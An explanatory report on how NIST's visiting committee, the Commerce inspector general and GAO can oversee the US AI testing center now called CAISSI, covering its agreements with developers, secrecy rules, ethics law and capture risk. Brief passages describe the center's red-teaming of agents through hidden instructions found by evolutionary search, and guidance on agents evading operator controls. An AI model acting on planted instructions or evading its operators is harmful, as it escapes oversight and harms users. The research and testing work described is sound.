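# Outside oversight of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation by NIST's visiting committee, the Commerce inspector general and GAO

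## What is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and who oversees it?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, for abilities that could endanger national security. It also writes guidance on how to measure and secure these models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it access to their models under voluntary written agreements. The center cannot order a company to hand over a model, and it cannot license a model or forbid its release.

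The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of scientists and engineers that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so the head of the center reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick. Three standing bodies outside the center can look into its work: NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

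The office has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In late September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so the range of systems the center tests stays the same.

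### What the center does

NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. Its listed tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The center also compares American systems with those of adversaries, searches the foreign ones for back doors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The last task listed is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

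In slides for a March briefing of its visiting committee, NIST (2026) sorted the center's testing into four kinds. One is automated evaluation of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. Another is national security evaluation, which tests for dangerous skills in cyber, chemical and biological work. The center chairs a task force for these evaluations, with members from the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A third is quick assessment of new Chinese models.

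The fourth kind concerns agents, models that act through software on a user's behalf. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. To study this, the center built an imitation of Google's office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a system that uses evolutionary search to find attacks, keeping and varying the attempts that come closest to success. The system also measures how much effort it takes to break each model. According to NIST's slides, Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and standard security benchmarks often overstate a model's resistance to an attacker who adapts.

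Some of this work doesn't need a developer's consent. Several of the Chinese models that the center has assessed are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can download them. But the center can see an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Reuters, in *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as the companies whose models the center tests.

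### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the institute at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Some of its senior technical staff came from the industry. Paul Christiano, who was named head of AI safety, had earlier led work on model alignment at OpenAI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In 2024 the institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also worked with its British counterpart to test models before developers released them to the public.

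The change of administration nearly ended the institute. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The institute's staff were not invited to the summit, and within days the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

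The institute continued under a new name that dropped the word "safety", and its stated purpose shifted toward helping industry and competing with China. Announcing the change in June 2025, Lutnick said that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell). NIST describes the change as the secretary re-establishing the institute.

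The center's daily work changed less than the language did. MeriTalk reported that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the center into law, told a House hearing that it had kept "many of the same functions" across the two administrations. The center also continued its agreements with developers and in May 2026 added new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

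The center has visibly cut back on publishing. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In November the Associated Press wrote in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because NIST has since issued guidance under the center's newest name on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The center's page also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16. That assessment may have been published before the stop took effect, or the stop may never have covered Chinese models.

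### Money, staff and legal footing

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center. A federal technology fund is also lending it $10 million in two yearly halves, which brings its funds for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer. By Transformer's count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation and put the center's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Obernolte has estimated that the American center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

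No statute had established the center as of July 2026, when Transformer reported that its duties had no basis in dedicated legislation. A House committee had marked up a bill to provide that basis, but the Associated Press' account of the center four months later does not mention such a law. The center therefore exists by decision of the executive branch, which can rename it, shrink it or give it other work without asking Congress. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has told Congress that he also favors establishing the center in law, with a focus on standards. When Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the new focus on security but said that lawmakers still had to secure enough resources and authority for the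 center.

### Who has led it

Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki *US AI Safety Institute*, and left a year later, soon after the change of administration. When NIST briefed its visiting committee in March 2026, the slides introduced the center through its chief of staff, Andrew Kane.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, as the center's next director, but within days replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Accounts of the switch differ. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", and her sources said the decision came while Burns was still onboarding. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping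 Down*, the Washington Post reported that the department asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic.

The Post's explanation fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nothing suggests that the White House was applying a general rule against ties to developers. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July. If the Post is right, Burns lost the position because of a tie to a developer the administration was quarreling with, not because anyone had found a conflict of interest.

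Fall resigned on July 20, 2026, three months after he started. The department gave Reuters no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported no link to any developer. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director of the center. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had led NIST for three weeks; NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation on July 6. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press found the post still vacant, with Raman filling in.

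The director of NIST supervises the head of the center. Since July one person has held both jobs, so the center has lost a layer of ordinary internal supervision.

Control of the center has meanwhile been moving toward the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters dispatch of October 12, relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. They would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited six months before to co-manage the center. The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported only that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Neither account describes a legal transfer of the center out of the Commerce Department, but such an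 arrangement matters for oversight because the inspector general's remit is the department's own programs and operations.

### Capture, and the case for close contact

Capture occurs when a public body drifts toward serving the firms it deals with instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Officials may depend on a firm for information, come to share its view of what is reasonable, or hope to work there, and any of these can unintentionally soften their judgments.

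The center seems vulnerable on several of these counts. A developer that dislikes a test result can withhold its next model, and the center has no legal power to demand access. Most of the people who best understand frontier models learned their trade at the developers. Two of the center's jobs can also conflict, because it must look for dangers in American models and defend American companies against foreign regulation. Transformer reported that some House members have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department because the department's role in promoting economic growth could conflict with ensuring safety.

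Critics who spoke to the Associated Press fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry, though the AP reported no case of a finding changed for a developer's sake. Their fear also mixes capture by firms with political control by the White House. Anthropic's experience suggests that political control can work against a firm as easily as for it.

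Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that a close relationship with developers helps the center test their models. According to NIST's slides, agreements with developers give the center privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the usual terms of service so that its staff may try to break a model's safeguards. The center reports the results to the developer in confidence, and the developer can then fix the problems the tests found. No law compels developers to provide this access, so a tester they distrusted could test only the public versions of their models.

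The British institute is a useful comparison because it also lacks direct regulatory powers. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. Voluntary access can evidently lead to findings that developers acknowledge publicly. The center may be absent from those documents because of its smaller budget, confidentiality or timidity, but the documents alone don't show which.

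OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. People who believe the center has been captured will think the company is trying to win its examiner's favor, while the center's defenders will think the company finds the examinations useful. Deciding between these views would require evidence of whether the center has delayed, softened or dropped unwelcome findings to keep its access. Any such evidence would be in drafts, correspondence and the agreements, which the public does not see.

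### Three kinds of outside oversight

The law requires the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (the visiting committee) to review NIST's policy, budget and programs. Its members come from outside the agency. They hear briefings, ask questions and make recommendations, which NIST can decline. The committee does not decide whether anyone has broken a rule. Its advice on the center now goes to a NIST director who is also running the center.

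The inspector general heads the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, which is part of the department but independent of the programs it reviews. The office conducts audits and investigations. In an audit, it compares a program with set criteria, such as a law, a contract or the agency's own procedures, and publishes a report with recommendations. A complaint that the center's testing was poorly managed would call for an audit. Because the center has no founding statute, auditors would have to take their criteria from general federal law, NIST's rules and the terms of the center's agreements. In an investigation, the office examines suspected misconduct by particular people or firms, which can lead to discipline or a referral to prosecutors. An allegation that an official had traded a favorable test result for a job offer would call for an investigation.

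GAO is Congress's audit agency and is outside the executive branch. Much of its work begins with a request from a congressional committee or a requirement in a law. Like the inspector general's auditors, it publishes findings and recommendations, but it answers to the legislators who write the center's budget and could write a statute for it. GAO cannot discipline the center's staff or rewrite its agreements with developers.

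Because these bodies are so different, it helps to compare their reach, meaning what each may see, what it has examined, and what it can make happen afterwards. A body can have one of these without the others. An auditor may have a broad legal right to records but never have asked the center for any. An advisory committee may hear from the center regularly but see only slides. A body that has read all of the center's agreements with developers may still be able only to recommend changes, leaving NIST, the secretary or Congress to act.

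## What passes between the center and AI developers?

The center and the developers have six points of contact. They negotiate agreements, they exchange models and test results, and the center decides what to publish about those results. People leave one side to work for the other. Developers give the center things of value, even if only free use of their models. Someone also chooses which models the center tests and what it tests them for. An overseer who suspected that the center had been lenient with a developer would look for evidence in the records of these contacts, most of which are closed to the public.

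### The terms of the agreements

The institute announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding records how two parties intend to work together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the two memoranda as a framework for research, testing and evaluation. Under them, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would conduct joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

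NIST may have signed a third memorandum with a developer without announcing it. Its slides for the visiting committee in March 2026 listed "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". UK AISI is the British institute, and GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. If all three memorandums are with developers, one developer besides OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by then. If the three include the British institute and the GSA, the count is too low, because those two plus OpenAI and Anthropic make four.

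On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* did not specify their legal form. According to NIST, the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research, and allow testing in classified settings. NIST also said the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy program. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified those partnerships as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

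The center soon took down the May notice. White House officials had told it to do so while they completed an executive order on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The agreements seem to have survived, since Reuters still named all five companies in July as developers whose models the center tests.

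NIST's notices paraphrase the agreements but don't reproduce them. It is unclear whether anyone has obtained a full text, for instance through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request. The summaries don't cover how long an agreement lasts, how a developer can end it, or what happens when the two sides disagree about a result. They also list no right for a developer to review a report before the center publishes it, though a one-line summary on a slide could easily omit one. Such rights are common in research agreements, usually to prevent publication of a partner's secrets.

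An overseer looking for undue influence here would compare the 2024 and 2026 texts and read the drafts in between. If the center had given up a right to publish, and the correspondence showed that a developer had demanded this as a condition of continued access, that would be strong evidence of capture. If the secretary's office had asked for the same change, it would point to political control instead.

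### How a CRADA works

The center has another legal form at its disposal, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created it in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could do research with companies, and the rules are in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. A CRADA goes through these steps:

1. The laboratory and its partner settle on a specified piece of research and on what each will contribute. The laboratory may provide staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but not money. The partner may provide any of these and money too.
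2. The laboratory's director decides whether to enter the agreement. The director must give special consideration to small businesses and prefer firms located in the United States that agree to manufacture there.
3. The head of the agency may reserve a right of review. He or she then has 30 days to reject the agreement or require changes, and must explain either decision to the director in writing.
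4. The parties do the research. If a laboratory employee makes an invention, the partner has an option on an exclusive license in a field that the two sides agreed beforehand. The government keeps a free license for its own use.
5. The agency keeps a record of every agreement it has made under the statute.

The statute also bars the laboratory, with no time limit, from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. If the research itself produces information that would have counted as confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory may withhold it for up to five years, even from FOIA requesters.

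No comparable statute governs a memorandum of understanding. Whether one is binding depends on its wording, and many state only intentions. NIST also signs memoranda with other government agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes one under which the center helps the GSA evaluate AI systems for federal agencies. A lawyer could still argue that some developer memoranda are CRADAs in substance, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties exchange, not by its title.

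The center has used CRADAs mostly with organizations that help it test. The partners NIST has named under CRADAs or data transfer agreements include the evaluation group METR, the data company Scale AI, the think tank RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. These partners give the center private benchmarks and proprietary data on how AI is spreading. The center has since signed a CRADA with the nonprofit OpenMined.

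### What the law keeps confidential

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, applies whatever form an agreement takes. A federal employee commits a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. The employee faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and must also lose the job. A tester who leaked details of an unreleased model could face these penalties.

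FOIA lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Agencies must normally notify a company before releasing information it has marked confidential, so that it can object and, if necessary, sue. A developer can therefore contest a FOIA release even if its agreement gives it no right to review the center's reports.

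It is less clear whether the center can withhold its own findings. The developer supplies the model, but the center produces the test result, so Exemption 4 does not obviously cover a result that reveals nothing else about the model. Under a CRADA, the five-year rule could still allow the center to withhold that result. Under a memorandum, the center would need another ground, such as classification or the exemption for internal deliberations. The type of agreement may therefore affect how long a bad result stays undisclosed.

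None of these rules automatically makes a whole agreement secret. FOIA requires an agency to release the parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. For example, a termination clause would be harder to withhold as a trade secret than a description of a model's architecture.

### Models go in, test results come out

According to NIST, developers often provide the center with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do, so a tester checking whether it could help design a weapon learns more from a version that doesn't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the testing through the interagency task force that the center chairs.

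By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released. NIST gave the total but did not list the models, dates or results, so the public can't tell how many tests revealed a serious problem or how often a developer changed a model in response.

Developers occasionally choose to reveal part of what they receive from the center. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published in September 2025, describes the company's work with the two institutes. OpenAI credited the American center with insights about two new vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. The developers' 2026 documentation credited the center with no results, but OpenAI's account shows that the center has shared results with at least one developer.

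To look for undue influence, an overseer could compare the raw test logs, the report the center sent to the developer, and the version that went to other agencies. A sign of influence might be a finding that appears in the logs but is missing from the later documents after a call from the company. A changed finding doesn't prove undue influence on its own, because developers know their models well and can have good technical grounds for objecting, such as that the testers used the wrong settings. The overseer would have to check whether the center reran the test, and whether it gave way as readily to objections that had no technical basis.

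### What the center publishes

In April 2026, the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It needed no one's consent to do so, and NIST published the results. The center compared the model with others on nine widely used public benchmarks covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It also used an internal test, PortBench, in which a model converts command-line tools from one programming language to another. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the comparison on the public benchmarks.

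Outsiders cannot check a pre-release test in this way, because the model is not available, the tested version may never be released, and the results usually stay between the center, the developer and other agencies. In late 2024, however, the center and the British institute published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The 2024 agreements evidently allowed publication, at least when the developer did not object.

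The known order to stop publishing came from White House officials, including Cairncross, who told the center to halt publication of its model assessments while the administration carried out a June 2 executive order, according to Hindustan Times. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation. On this evidence, the halt came from a struggle inside the government. OpenAI, meanwhile, was talking to the administration about the importance of preserving the center's power.

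According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the June order also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to run a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish its own research as far as possible.

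The halt was partial. Officials had given the instruction by the second week of June, before GLM-5.2 came out, so the center must have published its assessment of that Chinese model during the halt. NIST's news list also includes a joint evaluation by the center and the British institute, between items from late May and July. Most likely, the halt applied mainly to American models, or officials allowed exceptions.

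The assessments of Chinese models have changed too. In August Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the latest assessments no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI Action Plan had called for research on that subject. DeepSeek had no agreement that could have prevented the earlier findings on its models, so the subject was probably dropped for reasons within the government.

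An auditor checking for interference with publication would want written rules to judge the center's conduct against, and one such rule has become weaker. In an October letter to Lutnick, Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden (2026) wrote that the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. The Information Quality Act is less useful when an agency publishes nothing, but as Wyden's letter pointed out, it still requires agencies to ensure that what they publish is objective.

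The center's drafts, the comments on them and the date of each approval would show who had delayed a report and why. A developer might reasonably ask the center to delay publication until the developer had fixed a vulnerability, because publishing earlier would help attackers. If the developer asked for a delay until after a product launch, with no fix under way, the request would serve its sales.

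### People who change sides

Federal ethics law allows the center to hire from developers but restricts what the new official may work on. Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for an official to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects his or her own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. A test of one developer's model would almost certainly count as such a matter. The exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded securities, so it would not help an official who held shares in a private company.

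Selling the shares doesn't remove every restriction. For one year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can authorize the official to take part anyway. Collin Burns, the center's director for a few days in April, had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, Tom's Hardware reported. For a time, he would still have needed authorization to take part in the center's dealings with Anthropic. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before he joined in 2024, so the one-year period had passed.

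The rules for leaving are looser than many people assume. An official can go straight from the center to a developer. Section 207 of title 18 then limits contact with the government on the new employer's behalf:

- The former official may never try to influence the government on a specific matter, such as a particular agreement, in which he or she took a substantial part.
- For matters that were under the official's responsibility in the last year of service, the ban lasts two years.
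- A senior official may not lobby the former agency on any matter for one year.

These limits still allow a former official to advise the new employer behind the scenes, using general knowledge of how the center works. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the institute when it made its agreement with Anthropic, joined Anthropic in 2025, months after the change of administration. Such a move is lawful in itself, but officials' hope of making one is one possible cause of capture.

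Anyone can request copies of senior officials' financial disclosure reports and of waivers of the criminal conflict-of-interest rule. Lower-ranking staff, who may be the people who run the tests, file confidential reports. Officials who file public reports must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for an outside job. If an official filed that notice, an investigator could compare its date with the dates of the official's emails and edits to see whether the official toned down a developer's test report while discussing a job there.

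### Money, free access and the consortium

NIST's May notice and March slides mention no payments or computing credits from developers, and they do not explain who pays when the center runs a developer's model. A thorough test can involve many thousands of queries and long runs by agents, which could be expensive at public prices for an office with a small budget. If developers waive the charges, the center depends on them for computing as well as for access.

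The law on accepting such help depends on the type of agreement. A CRADA lets a laboratory accept money, staff, services and property from its partner, and the agreement should record what each side has promised. Without a CRADA, an agency generally needs specific authority to keep outside money, though a separate statute lets the commerce secretary accept gifts that support the department's work. An overseer would look for lists of contributions, waived invoices and records of gifts, and would want an explanation for a sudden increase in free computing during a dispute over a test result.

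Developers also contribute through the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST set up in 2024 to gather outside expertise on measuring AI. The consortium operates under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and has more than 280 member organizations. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. They can contribute expertise, products, data or models. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and organized its work into six task groups. NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

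The consortium gives its members a way to influence guidance meant for the industry. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that one of the consortium's task groups gave feedback on the practices. Developers have useful knowledge of such incidents, but they also have an interest in keeping the recommendations easy to follow. Only the drafts and comments would show whether the feedback improved the practices or just made them less demanding.

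The center can also receive help indirectly. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. It is the first benchmark from Scale's research partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale says it keeps the data away from models so that they cannot learn the answers in advance. But Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. That gives an overseer a reason to ask who at Scale has access to the questions and what terms the agreement sets for sharing them with investors or customers, though the stake alone doesn't show that Meta has seen them.

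### Choosing what to test

Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer has some control over what the center can test. It can offer one model and withhold another, or deliver a model so close to its release that the center has time for only a few tests. The names of the five developers with agreements are public, but there is no public record of which models they offered, which ones the center asked for or how long it had to test each.

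The administration influences the agenda too. Under the June order, the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may voluntarily submit them for review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September 10. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House has also sought American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tests them. If the British testers have to wait, outsiders lose one of the few ways to judge whether the center has missed something.

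Favoritism in the choice of tests is harder to detect than a softened report, because a test that never took place leaves no result. The best evidence would be the center's test plans, its requests for access, and its reasons for dropping each test it dropped. An overseer could then compare developers. If the center had tested four companies' models for help with biological weapons but skipped a fifth company's model at that company's request, the plans would show the gap even if the center had written nothing misleading about the fifth model.

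## What can NIST's visiting committee ask about the center, and what has it asked?

The visiting committee can ask NIST about anything the center does, but NIST has no legal duty to answer. The committee usually meets NIST's leaders two or three times a year. Center officials briefed the committee in June 2024 and March 2026, and the minutes of both meetings record no discussion of the terms on which developers give the center access to their models.

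### What the law gives the committee

Congress created the first visiting committee in 1901, in the law that founded NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. Its members had to visit the bureau at least once a year and report on its scientific work and equipment. Congress broadened the committee's job in 1988, when it turned the bureau into NIST. Section 278 of title 15 of the US Code now directs the committee to review NIST's general policy, organization, budget and programs, and to make recommendations within the policies set by the president and Congress. Because the center is a NIST program, the committee can review how it deals with developers.

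NIST's director appoints the committee's members. The statute requires at least nine, most of them from American industry, and none may work for the federal government. Together they should represent a cross-section of old and new industries. NIST repeats this rule in its meeting notices, such as the Federal Register's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2026). A term lasts three years, and a member who has served two full terms in a row must leave for at least a year.

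The committee must meet at least twice a year. The chair can call a meeting, and so can a third of the members by written request. The committee must also write an annual report, due within 30 days of the president's annual budget request. According to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*, the report goes to the commerce secretary for submission to Congress. The statute also lets the committee send the secretary and Congress extra reports on particular policy matters whenever it sees fit, so it could report on the center's dealings with developers.

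The statute gives the committee no right to documents, no power to summon witnesses and no power to make NIST reply. If NIST refused to show members a developer agreement, they could only object, including in a report to Congress. The statute does allow the committee up to four professional staff, whom the director appoints after consulting the chair and who work at the committee's direction. NIST's attendance lists since June 2024 don't identify anyone as committee staff. The official who runs the meetings, Stephanie Shaw, is a project manager in NIST's Program Coordination Office.

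A second law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), gives Shaw considerable control over the committee's meetings. As its designated federal officer, she must approve each agenda and attend each meeting, and she can adjourn a meeting if she thinks the public interest requires it.

FACA also affects what NIST is likely to show the members. Documents that an agency gives an advisory committee are open to the public unless a FOIA exemption covers them. If NIST gave members its agreement with OpenAI, it would have to be ready to justify withholding each confidential part from the public. NIST therefore has a reason to show members general slides even if it has nothing to hide from them.

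### The members and their employers

The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The visiting committee's chair at the time was Jason Matusow, the longtime head of Microsoft's standards group, and another member was Vinton Cerf, a Google vice president. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Google was a major investor in Anthropic. Neither Microsoft nor Google had announced its own agreement with the institute by then.

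Cerf's six years on the committee ended in December 2024, according to Locascio (2024), in *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*, the slides with which NIST's director at the time, Laurie Locascio, opened that October's meeting. Matusow was still in the chair in June 2025. The other members that year included:

- Mark Pierpoint, the vice chair, from the test-equipment maker Keysight
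- Gaurab Chakrabarti, who runs the chemicals company Solugen
- Joseph Broz, who has held a senior post in IBM's quantum business
- Monisha Ghosh, an engineer at the University of Notre Dame
- Michael Holland, a vice chancellor at the University of Pittsburgh
- Cherry Murray, a physicist who once ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science and later worked at the University of Arizona

IBM builds language models, but it is not among the five developers known to have agreements with the center.

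Matusow was no longer chair by February 2026 and did not attend the March meeting. Holland replaced him, with Murray as vice chair, and Pierpoint and Ghosh left, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes, March 27, 2026* (2026). Boeckl (2026) told the members in *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)* that the two newcomers were Stanley Cheung, an associate professor at North Carolina State University, and Donald Landry, the interim president of the University of Florida. Broz, Glenn Fox and Jacqueline Meszaros stayed on. Chakrabarti missed the March meeting but probably stayed on too, having joined only a year earlier. That makes eight members, one short of the legal minimum, so the director would have needed to appoint at least one more by late 2026.

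The committee has also become more academic. Of the four members NIST appointed in 2018, three came from companies (Lockheed Martin, Verizon and Keysight) and one from Stanford. Both of the 2026 newcomers work for universities, and so does the chair. The statute requires a majority of members to be "from industry", and the committee may no longer meet that requirement if only current jobs count. NIST might count earlier careers instead. Murray, for example, spent more than two decades at Bell Labs.

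None of the members who remained after March 2026 is known to work for one of the five developers. Google and Microsoft had apparently lost their places on the committee before they announced agreements with the center that May. Shareholdings and consulting fees are harder to rule out. The attendance lists don't give employers, and outside experts on federal committees normally file confidential financial reports.

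### Conflicts of interest and closed sessions

A Commerce Department lawyer briefs the members on ethics once a year. In February 2025 the briefing covered conflicts of interest, financial disclosure, lobbying, political activity and gifts, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 12, 2025 Virtual/Hybrid Meeting* (2025). Those subjects fit the legal status such experts usually have as special government employees, meaning temporary officials who keep their ordinary jobs.

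Special government employees are subject to section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law that also binds the center's staff. A member who works for a developer must stay out of any matter that specifically affects that developer, such as the terms of its agreement with the center. But a federal ethics regulation lets advisory committee members take part in matters of general application, such as NIST's policy on testing AI models, even if those matters affect their employer along with the rest of its industry. The committee's statute defines a quorum as a majority of the members who have no conflict in the matter at hand.

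Most of what NIST presents to the committee is general in this sense, so the rules would seldom have kept Matusow or Cerf out of a discussion of AI. They would matter more if the committee asked to see individual agreements. A Microsoft employee would then have to leave the room while the committee discussed Microsoft's agreement, and OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably object to a competitor's employee reading theirs. Although industry members know how technology companies work, NIST has good reason not to show them a rival's confidential material.

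Advisory committees must normally meet in public, but an agency can close a session if an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act applies. On June 16, 2026, NIST scheduled two closed hours for the committee to discuss NIST's organizational policy, current and future budgets, and related priorities with its senior leaders. According to the Federal Register (2026), a Commerce official performing the duties of chief financial officer approved the closure on the legal ground that early disclosure could significantly frustrate actions the agency might propose. NIST had also announced a partly closed meeting in the Federal Register's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2024).

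Other exemptions in the same law cover trade secrets and classified information, so NIST could brief the committee privately on a developer's agreement or a test result. Confidentiality would make such a briefing awkward to arrange, because members with a conflict of interest would have to stay out and the others would need security clearances to hear classified results.

### What members heard about the institute in 2024

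The institute was three months old when the committee met in February 2024. Locascio included it in her opening slides, but the day's sessions covered other topics, such as workplace safety, semiconductor research and international standards.

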